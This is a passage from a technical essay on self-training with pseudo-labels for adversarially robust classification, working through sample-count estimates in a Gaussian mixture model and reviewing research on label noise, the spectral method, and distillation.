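This is the supervised formula with γ²m in place of n, so a pseudo-labeled input counts as γ² ≈ 0.47 of a labeled one, and the learner needs about 860/0.47 ≈ 1,840 unlabeled inputs. The lean toward θ_int hardly matters here because it adds a vector of length 48 to θ_fin, compared with about 6,800 for the signal γμ and 23,000 for the rest of the noise.

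*Statistical and Algorithmic Insights for Semi-supervised Learning with Self-training* (Oymak and Gulcu, 2020) proves matching upper and lower bounds for this procedure, including the lean, and its formula gives the same 1,840. The formula also covers learners that discard inputs close to the decision boundary, where the pseudo-labels are least reliable. In this example, the best cutoff discards about a fifth of the inputs and reduces the number the learner must collect to about 1,660.

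All these counts assume the adversary can subtract the full 25, which is possible only if all the weights have the same magnitude. The weights of an averaging classifier are mostly noise at these sample sizes, so their magnitudes vary, and the adversary can typically subtract only about 20. A signal ratio of 23 is then enough, and the counts fall by about a third. The table also includes a learner that self-trains twice, described below.

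| Learner | Inputs needed if the adversary subtracts 25 | Inputs needed if the adversary subtracts 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled examples only | 860 | 560 |
| One label, one round of self-training | 1,840 | 1,200 |
| One label, two rounds of self-training | 900 | 600 |

The theorems require much more data, with 2,500 labeled examples for the supervised guarantee and 180,000 unlabeled inputs for Theorem 2. Most of the excess in the second number comes from γ. The proof uses γ ≥ 1/6 where the typical value is 0.68, and since γ enters squared, this raises the requirement by a factor of 17. The allowance for unfavorable noise adds another factor of 2, and looser steps elsewhere account for a factor of about 3. In this example, replacing labels with pseudo-labels roughly doubles the number of inputs needed, although the two guarantees differ by a factor of 72.

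The lower bound, by contrast, is too low. The formula ε²√(n₀d)/(8 log d) gives about 4, so no learner with four or fewer labeled examples can do meaningfully better than a constant answer, on average over μ. This figure is low partly because of the constant 8. Carmon and colleagues derive the formula from an inequality of Schmidt and colleagues, and evaluating that inequality directly shows that 15 labeled examples still leave an expected robust error of at least 49%. Between 15 and 560 labeled examples, some cleverer learner might succeed where averaging fails. Much of this range comes from the logarithm, because the proof stops working once the sample reveals a few of the 10⁸ coordinates, long before it reveals a typical one.

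The bound also applies to the total number of inputs, labeled and unlabeled, because a learner that has labels can ignore them. So self-training reduces how many inputs need labels, but the total must still meet the bound.

### A second round

Self-training still needs 1,840 inputs instead of 860 only because some pseudo-labels are wrong. A better intermediate classifier would remove this difference, and a few unlabeled inputs are enough to train one.

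Suppose the learner first pseudo-labels only 40 inputs. About six of the pseudo-labels are wrong, but the average over all 40 already has a signal ratio of √(0.47 × 40) ≈ 4.3. The learner then uses this average as a new intermediate classifier to pseudo-label a second, fresh batch, and gets only about one pseudo-label in 100,000 wrong. This makes γ almost exactly 1, so the second batch needs about 860 inputs, the same as with true labels. In total, the learner uses one label and about 900 unlabeled inputs. Even if 13 of the first 40 pseudo-labels are wrong, twice the expected number, the second round starts with an error of only about 1.3% and needs about 50 more inputs.

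Starting with five labels instead of one would achieve the same result. The first intermediate classifier would then be wrong on 1.3% of inputs, and a single round would need about 900 unlabeled inputs. The better choice depends on whether the four extra labels cost more than 40 unlabeled inputs plus a little computation.

Carmon and colleagues compare their procedure to two steps of expectation–maximization, a classical algorithm that alternates between guessing the hidden labels and re-estimating the class means. That algorithm normally reuses the same data at every step, but in this example a second round of self-training on the same 1,840 inputs would return the same classifier as the first. Each input has already contributed to θ_fin, so when the learner scores it again, that contribution adds about σ²d/m = 5.4 × 10⁸ in favor of the pseudo-label it already has. All the other inputs together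 contribute only about γd = 0.7 × 10⁸ toward the true label, so no pseudo-label changes. An input's own contribution stops dominating only when the batch exceeds roughly σ²/γ, or 15,000 inputs.

The effect is weaker when the batch is about as large as the dimension. In Oymak and Gulcu's simulations with d = 400 and 20 labels, repeated rounds on the same inputs improved on a single round. But three rounds on fresh batches did noticeably better than 20 rounds on one batch, which tended to get stuck at a poor solution. The comparison somewhat favors fresh batches, since three of them contain three times as many inputs as one.

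Independence is also easy to lose in practice. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, restate the one-label theorem to motivate consistency regularization, which trains a network to give matching predictions on different versions of an image. They note that work on adversarial training usually rules out extra data to keep comparisons fair, so randomly altered copies of the labeled images replace the unlabeled inputs. The proof does not cover these copies because they share most of their content with the originals and so are not independent of them.

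### More rounds

Each round of this procedure starts a new average, so the last batch alone limits the final signal ratio. Earlier batches matter only through the quality of the last pseudo-labels. A third round on just 40 inputs would therefore lower the signal ratio from 28 to about 6. It makes sense to start with small batches and use the largest last.

A learner can avoid this forgetting by adjusting its weights slightly in each round instead of replacing them. Takahashi (2022) studied both approaches for a mixture of two Gaussians in *The Role of Pseudo-Labels in Self-Training Linear Classifiers*, using a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous but usually predicts such quantities accurately. If only a few rounds are available, large updates based on the more reliable pseudo-labels work best. With many rounds, small updates work better when combined with soft pseudo-labels,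 which express a degree of confidence. The classifier's direction then improves gradually and picks up almost no noise.

More rounds of self-training do not always help. *Information-Theoretic Characterization of the Generalization Error for Iterative Semi-Supervised Learning* (He, Yan and Tan, 2021) tracks the gap between training and test loss over successive fresh batches. The gap shrinks at first and soon levels off when the two Gaussian classes overlap little, but it grows with each round when they overlap a lot. Regularization, a penalty on large weights, reduces this growth. A classifier with a small gap can still have a high error rate.

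In linear regression, where the learner predicts a number instead of a class, too many rounds of self-training can make the model worse. Wu, Yang and Sun (2026), in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, analyzed repeated self-training on fresh inputs when the model has more weights than data points. The early rounds remove noise, but each round also loses part of the signal, so the test error first falls and then rises. This doesn't happen in the Gaussian model because every fresh input contains μ, so each new average is centered on a multiple of μ. In linear regression, the inputs contain no information about the weights the learner is trying to estimate, so a later model cannot use them to recover the signal that an earlier one lost.

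Repeated rounds can also make up for a very poor initial classifier. When a classifier's signal ratio s is small, γ is about 0.8s, and the next round multiplies s by about 0.8√(m/n₀). The signal ratio therefore increases if the batch has more than about 1.6n₀ inputs and is large enough for the slight majority of correct pseudo-labels to show up reliably.

Take n₀ = 1,000, d = 10⁸ and only ten labels, a hundredth of what Theorem 2 requires. The first intermediate classifier has a signal ratio of 0.1 and is wrong on 46% of inputs. With a fresh batch of 10,000 unlabeled inputs in each round, its standard error typically develops like this:

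| Rounds completed | Signal ratio | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 46% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.63 | 26% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 7% |
| 4 | 2.7 | 0.3% |
| 5 | 3.1 | 0.1% |

After that, one large batch with almost perfect pseudo-labels can raise the signal ratio as far as robustness requires.

*Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models* (Frei, Zou and colleagues, 2021) proves a general result of this kind for standard error. It allows any noise that is rotationally symmetric, concentrated around its center and free of extreme outliers, and the learner takes one small gradient step per fresh batch. If the intermediate classifier's error is below a certain constant, the final classifier's error comes within any chosen η of the best possible, using on the order of d/η² unlabeled inputs, up to logarithmic factors. Training the intermediate classifier takes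 on the order of d labels, many more than in the example above, because the distance between the classes and the noise per coordinate both stay fixed as d grows. Under those conditions, averaging also needs a number of labels proportional to d before it does much better than chance.

Their theorem requires a reasonably good first classifier, but the ten-label calculation starts from one that is barely better than guessing. In that calculation, nearly all the information about the direction of μ comes from the unlabeled inputs. The labels provide little more than a slight initial tilt toward μ rather than −μ.

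## Finding the class direction without labels and its sign with one

If labels provide little more than a rough starting direction, a learner might not need them until the last step. The learner of Zhai and colleagues finds the line through μ and −μ from unlabeled inputs alone, then uses one labeled example to decide which direction along it corresponds to the positive class.

### Why the inputs vary most along μ

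Take any direction v of length 1 and project an input onto it. The result is xᵀv = y·μᵀv + noise, and its average square is

(μᵀv)² + σ².

The label drops out because y² = 1 for both classes. The noise contributes the same σ² in every direction, so only the first term depends on v. It equals d when v points along μ and zero when v is perpendicular to μ.

In matrix form, the covariance of the mixture is σ²I + μμᵀ. Multiplying this matrix by μ gives (σ² + d)μ, and multiplying it by any vector w perpendicular to μ gives σ²w. So μ is the leading eigenvector, the direction that the matrix stretches the most. This relies on the noise being equal in all directions, since the data could vary more along a noisier direction than along μ.

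The learner therefore takes two steps:

1. From m unlabeled inputs, it computes the unit vector v that maximizes the sum of (x_iᵀv)². This is principal component analysis, a standard tool of statistics.
2. It takes one labeled example (x, y), keeps v if y·xᵀv is positive, and switches to −v otherwise.

The second step is unavoidable, because v and −v have the same average square.

### The theorem and its proof

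Theorem 4 of Zhai and colleagues assumes that ‖μ‖² = d, that σ is at most a constant times d^(1/4), and that ε ≤ ½. The condition on σ keeps n₀ bounded as d grows. For large enough d, with one labeled example and on the order of d unlabeled inputs, the classifier has a robust error of at most 1% with high probability.

The proof starts with the direction. Let τ be the distance between v and the unit vector μ/√d, with the sign of v chosen so that it points toward μ. Zhai and colleagues take a bound on τ from a textbook by Martin Wainwright. If m > d and σ√((σ² + d)/(md)) < 1/128, then with high probability

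τ ≤ c₀σ√((σ² + d)/(md)) + ½,

where c₀ is a constant. (The ½ is a choice. A smaller value would make the bound more likely to fail.) With m of order d, the first term shrinks like d^(−1/4), so τ is at most about ½. Two unit vectors at distance τ have inner product 1 − τ²/2, which makes μᵀv at least about ⅞√d. An estimate of the direction that is off by 29 degrees is good enough for the theorem.

The labeled example then determines the sign. If v points toward μ, the choice is wrong exactly when v misclassifies that example. The probability of this is Q(μᵀv/σ), which is also v's standard (non-robust) classification error on new inputs, and in this setting it vanishes as d grows.

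Finally, the adversary can lower μᵀv by at most ε‖v‖₁, which is no more than ½√d, so at least about ⅜√d remains. This remainder divided by σ still grows like d^(1/4), so the robust error falls below 1%.

### Where the order d comes from

Self-training needs only on the order of √(n₀d) inputs, far fewer than d. Theorem 4 requires m > d because of the textbook bound. That bound's other condition requires about 128²·√(n₀d) inputs, which is the right order but with a large constant.

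Bounds of this type often break down when the dimension exceeds the sample size. The lecture notes *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) derive a similar one and call it uninformative when d is much larger than the number of inputs. Their starting point is still useful here, though. It limits the angle α between the true and estimated directions by

sin α ≤ 2E / (gap between the two largest eigenvalues),

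where E is the largest error of the sample covariance in any direction. In the Gaussian model the gap is d, so it grows with the dimension. A rough calculation gives E/d ≈ √r + r, with r = √(n₀d)/m. The limit on the angle therefore becomes informative at about m = 8√(n₀d), even if m is much smaller than d.

### What the spectral method achieves

A sharper answer comes from the theory of spiked covariance matrices, which describe equal noise in all directions plus a few directions of extra variance. Let ν = ‖μ‖²/σ² be the size of the spike relative to the noise, and γ = d/m the ratio of dimensions to inputs. The standard formula for the squared cosine of the angle between v and μ is

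cos²α ≈ (1 − γ/ν²) / (1 + γ/ν),

provided ν² > γ. Otherwise, the limit is zero. In the Gaussian model ν = √(d/n₀), so γ/ν² = n₀/m and γ/ν = √(n₀d)/m. Multiplying cos²α by ‖μ‖²/σ² gives the squared signal ratio:

s² ≈ (1 − n₀/m) / (√(n₀/d) + n₀/m).

This value is calculated from a general formula, and Zhai and colleagues do not prove a result this precise. Without the factor 1 − n₀/m, it would equal the squared signal ratio of the averaging classifier trained on m labeled examples. *Sharp optimal recovery in the two-component Gaussian Mixture Model* (2018) uses that fully labeled value in a lower bound on clustering error, where it determines the chance that an average of correctly signed inputs misclassifies an input left out of the average.

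Solving for the number of inputs shows that the spectral method needs 1 + 1/s² times as many inputs as the averaging classifier to reach signal ratio s. The table gives results for n₀ = 1,000, d = 10⁸ and ε = ¼, assuming that the adversary can reduce the signal ratio by the maximum amount.

| Target | Signal ratio | Inputs needed, all labeled | Inputs needed, one labeled | Chance that one label gives the wrong sign |
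|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error 16% | 1.0 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 16% |
| Standard error 2.3% | 2.0 | 4,100 | 5,100 | 2.3% |
| Standard error 0.1% | 3.1 | 9,800 | 10,900 | 0.1% |
| Robust error 0.1% | 7.5 | 69,200 | 70,400 | practically 0 |

With one label instead of 69,200, the robust classifier needs about 1,200 more inputs. Labels matter most in the first row, where learning without them takes twice as many inputs and a single label often gives the wrong sign. A few more labels make the sign more reliable. If the learner sums y·xᵀv over k labeled examples, the chance of a wrong sign falls to Q(√k·s), which is 0.08% for ten labels in the first row.

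In the earlier example with n₀ = 1 and d = 10⁸, the averaging classifier needs about 860 labels to be robust, and the spectral method needs roughly one more input. The conditions in the proof of Theorem 4 would require about 160 million inputs.

### Does the formula hold when d is much larger than m?

Statisticians first derived the formula for problems where d and m grow in proportion and the spike stays fixed. Here d/m and the spike both grow without limit, so the formula needs checking.

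Robustness at a fixed ε requires on the order of √(n₀d) inputs. Shen, Shen and colleagues (2013) cover that range, including dimensions far larger than the sample, in *Surprising Asymptotic Conical Structure in Critical Sample Eigen-Directions*. In the notation used here, they prove that cos²α tends to 1/(1 + √(n₀d)/m). This agrees with the formula, because n₀/m tends to zero in that range. Their theorem assumes normally distributed data, but the inputs of a mixture form two clumps along μ.

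Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Fundamental Limits of Low-Rank Matrix Estimation with Diverging Aspect Ratios*, take the clumps into account. They show that when m is of order √(n₀d), the leading eigenvector of the matrix of inner products between inputs recovers nearly all the labels, up to a common sign. They also prove that a learner without labels can estimate the direction as well as one that knows every label. If the coordinates of μ are normally distributed, the best achievable cos²α is again 1/(1 + √(n₀d)/m). This second theorem excludes two equally common classes at μ and −μ because unlabeled data can't distinguish μ from −μ there, an obstacle that one labeled example removes.

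*Spiked Singular Values and Vectors under Extreme Aspect Ratios* (Feldman, 2021) covers smaller samples, with m of order n₀. The projections x_iᵀv act as implied labels for the inputs, and Feldman proves that their squared correlation with the true labels tends to 1 − n₀/m. This is the extra factor in the formula, so it measures the loss from having to guess the labels. The correlation tends to 0 when m ≤ n₀.

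A better algorithm cannot lower this threshold. Montanari and Wu prove that, in the limit of large m and d/m, no method can sort the inputs into their classes better than chance when m ≤ n₀ and the coordinates of μ are random. By contrast, n₀ labeled examples give a classifier with 16% error. Labels therefore provide much more than the sign of the class direction when the learner has few inputs, but robustness in high dimension requires far more than n₀ inputs.

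Just above the threshold, the learner can sort inputs by class while learning almost nothing about where the class centers are. Feldman shows that v becomes perpendicular to μ in the limit, even though the implied labels are informative. In the second row of the table, v is 84 degrees from μ but misclassifies only 2.3% of inputs. Montanari and Wu found something similar in genetic data with added noise, using samples of 60 people and 100,000 genetic positions per person. For several pairs of population groups, a standard clustering method sorted people better than chance, but the group centers it estimated from two separate samples were not significantly correlated.

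### Comparison with expectation–maximization

Like self-training, the spectral method averages inputs using guessed labels. The leading eigenvector v is proportional to the sum of (x_iᵀv)·x_i, so each input enters with its own projection as a weight. Repeatedly replacing v by this sum and rescaling it is the power method, a standard way to compute leading eigenvectors. Carmon and colleagues remark that expectation–maximization can also use unlabeled data in the Gaussian model, and it fits the same pattern. When σ is known, the three methods differ only in the weight they give to input x_i:

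| Method | Weight of x_i, given the current θ |
|---|---|
| Self-training | sign of x_iᵀθ |
| Expectation–maximization | tanh(x_iᵀθ/σ²) |
| Power method | x_iᵀθ |

In expectation–maximization, each input's weight is the expected value of its label if θ were the true mean. This weight is given by tanh, which is nearly linear around zero and levels off at −1 and +1, so the algorithm behaves like the power method for inputs near the decision boundary and like self-training for inputs far from it.

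This difference matters when a learner reuses one batch. In the earlier example, a second round of self-training on the same 1,840 inputs changes nothing. Expectation–maximization started from the first round's classifier would make no progress either, because each input's own contribution to θ adds about d/m ≈ 54,000 to the argument of tanh, far beyond where tanh levels off.

The power method keeps the sizes of the projections, so small corrections accumulate. In this example, each step strengthens the correct direction by about 17% relative to the others. Montanari and Wu first subtract each point's own contribution, which here would raise the gain to about twentyfold per step. They also use the m × m matrix of inner products instead of the d × d covariance, which is much larger when d is much bigger than m.

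Expectation–maximization has an advantage near the threshold because it uses the fact that every label is +1 or −1. With m = 2n₀, the signs of the projections match about 84% of the true labels. The best possible method gets about 87% by Montanari and Wu's formula, and they reach this optimum with a related iterative algorithm that starts from the spectral solution. In their simulations with 100 inputs in 2,000 dimensions, several standard clustering methods, including expectation–maximization, began to beat chance near the predicted threshold.

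### Later analyses of self-training

Later work on self-training in Gaussian mixtures mostly leaves out the adversary. Frei and colleagues, Takahashi, and Oymak and Gulcu analyze only standard error. Whether their results have implications for robustness depends on what each analysis measures.

Frei and colleagues guarantee a standard error within η of the best possible. When the classes are well separated, this guarantee only weakly constrains the classifier's direction. With n₀ = 1 and d = 10⁸, a classifier with a signal ratio of 5 has a standard error of 0.00003%, which is practically optimal, but its robust error is close to 100% because the adversary can subtract 20 or more from that ratio. In the setting of Frei and colleagues, the distance between the classes stays fixed, so the signal ratio is bounded and a near-optimal error forces θ close to μ. Robustness then makes sense only against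 perturbations that shrink as d grows.

Takahashi's analysis is easier to apply to robust error. For one version of self-training, with a squared loss and very small updates, it gives a formula for the cosine between the classifier's weights and the true class direction. This cosine gives the signal ratio, which in turn gives a bound on robust error. Oymak and Gulcu also track this alignment but, as Frei and colleagues point out, do not show that self-training converges to the best classifier.

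Takahashi also finds that repeated self-training does clearly worse than training on true labels when one class is much more common than the other and the classifier has an adjustable threshold. The threshold and the weights get out of proportion, a problem that doesn't appear in the balanced Gaussian model. Keeping the first classifier's threshold and moving gradually from soft to hard pseudo-labels closes most of the gap. Class imbalance doesn't affect the direction found by the spectral method, because the average of xxᵀ is σ²I + μμᵀ for any class proportions, as long as the learner doesn't subtract the mean of the inputs first.

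Frei and colleagues use on the order of d labels to train their first classifier, and the spectral method could also replace most of these. Their noise is the same in all directions, so the leading eigenvector computed from a similar number of unlabeled inputs, perhaps larger by a logarithmic factor, should be accurate enough to start from. A few labels would then determine its sign.

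## What wrong pseudo-labels do

If the intermediate classifier mislabels a fraction p of the unlabeled inputs, the signal in the average shrinks by the factor γ = 1 − 2p from the self-training proof, while the noise still falls only in proportion to 1/√m. Getting back to the same signal ratio therefore multiplies the number of inputs by about

1/(1 − 2p)².

The table applies this rule to the earlier example with d = 10⁸, n₀ = 1 and ε = ¼, where about 860 correctly labeled inputs are enough for a robust error of 10⁻³.

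| Wrong pseudo-labels | Signal that survives | Multiple of inputs | Inputs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1 | 860 |
| 16% | 68% | 2.1 | 1,840 |
| 33% | 33% | 9 | 7,700 |
| 45% | 10% | 100 | 86,000 |
| 50% | 0% | no limit | no number is enough |

The proven bound, γ ≥ 1/6, is well down this table, at an error rate of 42% and a multiple of 36. If the error rate is above 50%, the average points toward −μ, so more inputs make the learner more reliably wrong.

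A wrong label harms learning much more than a missing one. When a third of the pseudo-labels are wrong, the learner needs 9 times as many inputs as it would with correct labels, but it would need only 1.5 times as many if it could identify and discard the mislabeled inputs.

### Why averaging tolerates the errors

The rule would hold exactly if the label errors were random. Pseudo-label errors depend on the noise, but only on its component along θ_int, so the noise in the other d − 1 directions still averages out.

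The lean toward θ_int does not average out, but it is small in the example. Even at an error rate of 45%, its length is 79, compared with 1,000 for the surviving signal. The lean matters more in lower dimensions. With d = 10,000, n₀ = 1 and the same error rate, the signal ratio levels off at about 7.9 however many inputs the learner collects, while with random flips it would approach 10. An adversary with ε = ¼ can subtract at most 2.5 from the ratio, so the classifier is still robust.

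The tolerance for wrong pseudo-labels also depends on how the learner uses them. Each input has weight 1/m in the average, and the learner never increases that weight to make the classifier agree with a particular label. A learner that adjusts its classifier until it reproduces every label does not limit the influence of a wrong label in this way.

### Mislabeled photographs

Uesato and colleagues tested how wrong pseudo-labels affect neural networks. They split 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images in half. They trained intermediate classifiers on the first half and the final classifier on the second, where 4,000 images kept their true labels and 16,000 received pseudo-labels.

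They produced correlated label errors by training intermediate classifiers on 500 to 20,000 images, which gave error rates from 48% down to 7%. They produced random errors by replacing the true labels of some images with a wrong class picked at random. They then trained the final classifier adversarially and compared it with the best method that used no unlabeled images.

| | Correlated errors | Random errors |
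|---|---|---|
| Range in which robust accuracy stayed nearly flat | 7% to 23% | 1% to 20% |
| Highest error rate | 48% | about 50% |
| Advantage over the baseline at that rate | 6.3 points | 8.0 points |

Even with half the pseudo-labels randomly wrong, robust accuracy fell by less than 10 points. For comparison, Uesato and colleagues trained networks without an attack and measured standard accuracy. Correlated errors, which a network copies when it learns mostly from another network's answers, did much more damage there. Accuracy fell by 0.78 points for each additional percentage point of wrong pseudo-labels.

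Their explanation is that the unlabeled images mainly reduce the stability term. If an image of a frog is labeled "truck", adversarial training still pushes the network to give the same answer for the image and all its perturbed copies. The image is of little use for learning what a frog is, but it still helps the network become stable around frogs. On unlabeled images, one variant of their method penalizes only changes in the network's prediction. It uses no pseudo-labels, so errors in them cannot affect it.

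The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it. Robust accuracy counts images that the network classifies correctly and stably. Wrong pseudo-labels might cause errors mainly on images where an attack would have succeeded anyway. Robust accuracy would then stay flat even if the unlabeled images did not improve stability. Measuring the stability term separately would show whether this happened. The comparison with standard accuracy also changes both the training method and the kind of error measured.

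In the correlated case, the error rate also changes with the number of labels used to train the intermediate classifier. The pseudo-labels with 7% errors came from a classifier trained on 20,000 labels, five times as many as the final classifier was given directly. Every final classifier was also trained on 4,000 true labels, so the experiment cannot show what happens when nearly all the information about the classes comes from a poor intermediate classifier.

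A 50% error rate is also less severe with ten classes than with two. With two classes, labels that are randomly wrong half the time contain no information, but with ten, the correct class still gets 50% of the labels and each wrong class gets under 6%. At an error rate of p, the correct class's lead over each wrong class is multiplied by 1 − 10p/9, which is 0.44 at p = 50% and reaches zero only at 90%. If the averaging rule carried over to networks, which nobody has shown, 16,000 images would be worth about 9,700 correctly labeled ones with 20% of their labels randomly wrong, and about 3,200 with 50% wrong. A slow decline up to 20% and a remaining benefit at 50% are therefore roughly what one would expect even if stability played no special role.

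### When a classifier fits every wrong label

Other theoretical work finds that wrong labels can destroy robustness while leaving standard accuracy intact. It concerns classifiers that interpolate, meaning they reproduce every label in their training set, including the wrong ones. Large neural networks can do this and still classify new images well.

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, gave a condition under which interpolation makes a classifier vulnerable. Suppose that K balls of radius ρ together contain at least a fraction c₁ of all inputs. Each ball has probability at least c₂/K and contains inputs of only one class. The learner receives m examples, and each label is wrong with probability η, independently of everything else. If

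m ≥ (K/(ηc₂)) · log(K/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all m labels has a robust error of at least c₁ against perturbations of size 2ρ.

The proof only has to show that each ball contains a mislabeled example. One example lands in a given ball with a wrong label with probability at least ηc₂/K. The chance that none of the m examples lands there with a wrong label is at most e^(−ηc₂m/K), which is at most δ/K by the condition on m. Summing over the K balls, the probability that some ball has no mislabeled example is at most δ. If every ball has one, any new input in a ball lies within 2ρ of a mislabeled example. The classifier fits that example's wrong label, so the adversary can cause an error by moving the input to that point.

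With 100 equally likely balls, 5% wrong labels and δ = 1%, about 18,400 examples are enough to make every input in the balls vulnerable. This holds for any classifier and training method. The standard error can still be practically zero, since the classifier may be wrong only at the mislabeled points.

Real data need not come in such convenient balls. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, removed the requirement that each ball have a minimum probability and a single class. They take any bounded, closed region C and let N be the smallest number of balls of radius ρ/2 that cover it. If

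m ≥ (8N/(P(C)η)) · log(2N/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every interpolating classifier has a robust error of at least P(C)/4 against perturbations of size ρ. The labels again have to be wrong independently at a uniform rate η.

N usually grows exponentially with the dimension. If inputs were spread over all possible 784-pixel images, the size of an MNIST image, the theorem would require a number of examples that is hundreds of digits long. Paleka and Sanyal show that no better general bound exists. They construct a classifier for inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions. It fits 1.01^d noisy examples, but its robust error still tends to zero as d grows.

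### Fitting wrong labels without losing robustness

The Gaussian model contains an example of such harmless interpolation. With d = 10⁸, the classifier averaged from 1,840 pseudo-labeled inputs reproduces all its pseudo-labels, including nearly 300 wrong ones, so a second round on the same inputs changes nothing. Yet its robust error is about 10⁻³. Two inputs typically differ by about 140 in a coordinate, and the adversary can move each coordinate by only ¼, so it cannot move a new input to a mislabeled training input.

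Fitting wrong labels is therefore not enough to make a classifier vulnerable. The theorems apply only when there are so many examples that almost every new input has a mislabeled neighbor, but neural networks become vulnerable with far fewer. Sanyal and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with some of the labels replaced at random. The error under attack rose sharply, while the standard error grew much more slowly. They also built a simpler task from two digit images plus random noise. With too little noise for the network to memorize the wrong labels, both errors stayed low. With more noise, the network fitted the wrong labels, and for a range of rates of wrong labels, attacks succeeded far more often even though accuracy on new inputs remained almost perfect.

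Paleka and Sanyal attribute this gap between theory and practice to the way networks fit isolated points. A classifier can in principle give the wrong answer only at a single point, but a network tends to change its answer over a wider region, particularly along directions where the data hardly vary. An adversary can reach that region from many correctly classified inputs.

The same effect can be calculated in linear regression. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) studies a model with more weights than examples, using the shortest weight vector that fits all the data. Under the paper's conditions, as the number of examples grows, the error on unperturbed inputs approaches the unavoidable noise level, while the error under attack grows without limit for perturbations of any fixed Euclidean length. Fitting the noise takes large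 weights in directions in which inputs barely vary. Those weights hardly affect ordinary predictions, but an adversary can push inputs along those directions. If the labels contain no noise, the fitted weight vector is a projection of the true one, so it cannot be longer than the true one, and the model stays robust.

### Why pseudo-labels differ from random noise

The last observation applies to pseudo-labels too. Suppose an intermediate linear model produces the labels for a linear regression. The labels may all be wrong, but they contain no random noise, because they are an exact linear function of the inputs. The shortest weight vector that fits them is a projection of the intermediate model's weights, so it cannot be longer than those weights.

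Classification is similar. The theorems rely on wrong labels being scattered independently among correct ones, but an intermediate classifier assigns labels by a fixed rule. In a region where it assigns the same label to every input, no two pseudo-labels conflict. If that label is wrong, the final classifier will probably be wrong there too, which increases its standard error but does not make it unstable. An ordinary network does assign a different label somewhere in almost every perturbation set, but unmodified inputs rarely fall on those spots.

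This fits Uesato and colleagues' finding that correlated errors reduced standard accuracy almost one for one but reduced robust accuracy much less.

Human labeling errors are not uniform either, and they do less damage than uniform errors. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks to fit every label in versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which people had mislabeled about 9% and 40% of the images, respectively. Both datasets produced more robust networks than the same rate of uniform errors did. On CIFAR-10, the network trained with human errors was almost as robust as one trained on clean labels. People erred more often on unusual images, which have few close neighbors among the test images. An intermediate classifier probably does too. But the resemblance is limited, because correlated errors did slightly more damage than random ones in the experiment of Uesato and colleagues.

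Adversarial training also makes wrong labels harder to fit, since the network has to give the wrong answer throughout the perturbation set around each mislabeled example. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of the MNIST training images. Standard training fitted all of them. Adversarial training left 997 training images misclassified, 994 of which had random labels.

This resistance is very precise but not strong. Random labels on 15% of 60,000 images should produce about 8,100 wrong ones, so the adversarially trained network still fitted roughly seven out of eight wrong labels. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that networks can even memorize adversarial examples with completely random labels, although whether training converges depends on the method.

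Stopping training early helps because networks learn correct labels first. In the two-digit task, the network had found a good decision boundary after 20 steps and had fitted all the wrong labels by step 160, when attacks succeeded much more often. Changing the errors during training also prevents memorization. In *NoiLIn*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021) flipped a new random set of labels in each pass through CIFAR-10. This reduced robust overfitting, the decline in robust test accuracy late in adversarial training. Errors that change with every pass average out over training, much as they do in the Gaussian model. Pseudo-labels usually stay fixed, so a network has time to memorize the wrong ones.

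### Recent evidence on labels from other models

Adversarial training can also make a wrong pseudo-label more harmful, because the attack works against the assigned label, not the true one. If an image of a frog is labeled "truck", the attack moves it away from "truck", possibly making it look more like a frog, and the network is then trained to classify the result as a truck. *FrameShield* (2025), which proposes a method for detecting unusual events in video, argues in its appendix that wrong pseudo-labels do more harm in adversarial than in standard training and can prevent the model from converging. The method therefore adds artificial anomalies to its training data. Anomalies may be an especially difficult case because they are rare, so a few missed ones can be a large share of the total.

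Labels can cause memorization even when they are correct. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) studies a student network that learns from the output probabilities of a robust teacher network. Lee and Chung trained 60 networks of the same architecture with six methods and looked for training images that every network misclassified at its most robust stage. They found 5,217 such images among the 50,000 in CIFAR-10 for ResNet-18, a fairly small network, and 1,559 for a much larger network.

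Their theory explains why such images harm robustness. In a simplified two-layer network, some examples have only one robust feature, and the student cannot represent it. If the teacher labels these examples confidently and correctly, the student fits them by memorizing their noise. An adversary can exploit the memorized noise on new inputs, and the student's robust error approaches ½ or more. If the teacher is undecided on these examples, the student does not memorize them, and its robust error tends to zero.

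Experiments support this. Lee and Chung compared two teachers using five training methods. Students of the teacher that was confident on the hard images averaged 40.7% robust accuracy, 7.2 points below their peak during training. Students of the uncertain teacher averaged 50.6%, only 0.5 points below their peak. The two teachers differ in more than their confidence, but across a larger collection of public models, those that were more uncertain on the hard images also tended to have more robust students.

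This could also be a problem for self-training, which usually gives each image a single definite label even when the intermediate classifier was unsure. But the effect may be weaker there, because distillation reuses the original training images, while self-training adds many new ones and so gives the network less opportunity to memorize each one.

Inputs with uncertain pseudo-labels may still be worth keeping. In the Gaussian model, leaving out inputs near the decision boundary reduced the amount of data needed, but Ghosh, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction*, do nearly the opposite with images. They mostly keep unlabeled images close to the intermediate classifier's boundary, where its pseudo-labels should be least reliable, and mix in some from further away. With a fifth to a tenth of the unlabeled data, their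 networks were almost as robust as networks trained on all of it. A small perturbation can most easily change the predictions for images near the boundary, so these images can help a network learn stable predictions even if more of their pseudo-labels are wrong.

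## Where the assumptions of the Gaussian model fail

In the Gaussian model, wrong pseudo-labels mostly just slow learning down, and a few labels are enough. These results depend on assumptions that real data may not meet. They assume that every unlabeled input belongs to one of the two classes, that the noise is equally strong in all directions, and that a sufficiently accurate classifier is also robust. They also assume that the intermediate classifier beats chance and that the classes form two clusters that the adversary cannot push inputs between. When some of these assumptions fail, self-training still works with more inputs, but when others fail, it doesn't work no matter how many inputs it uses.

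### Irrelevant inputs

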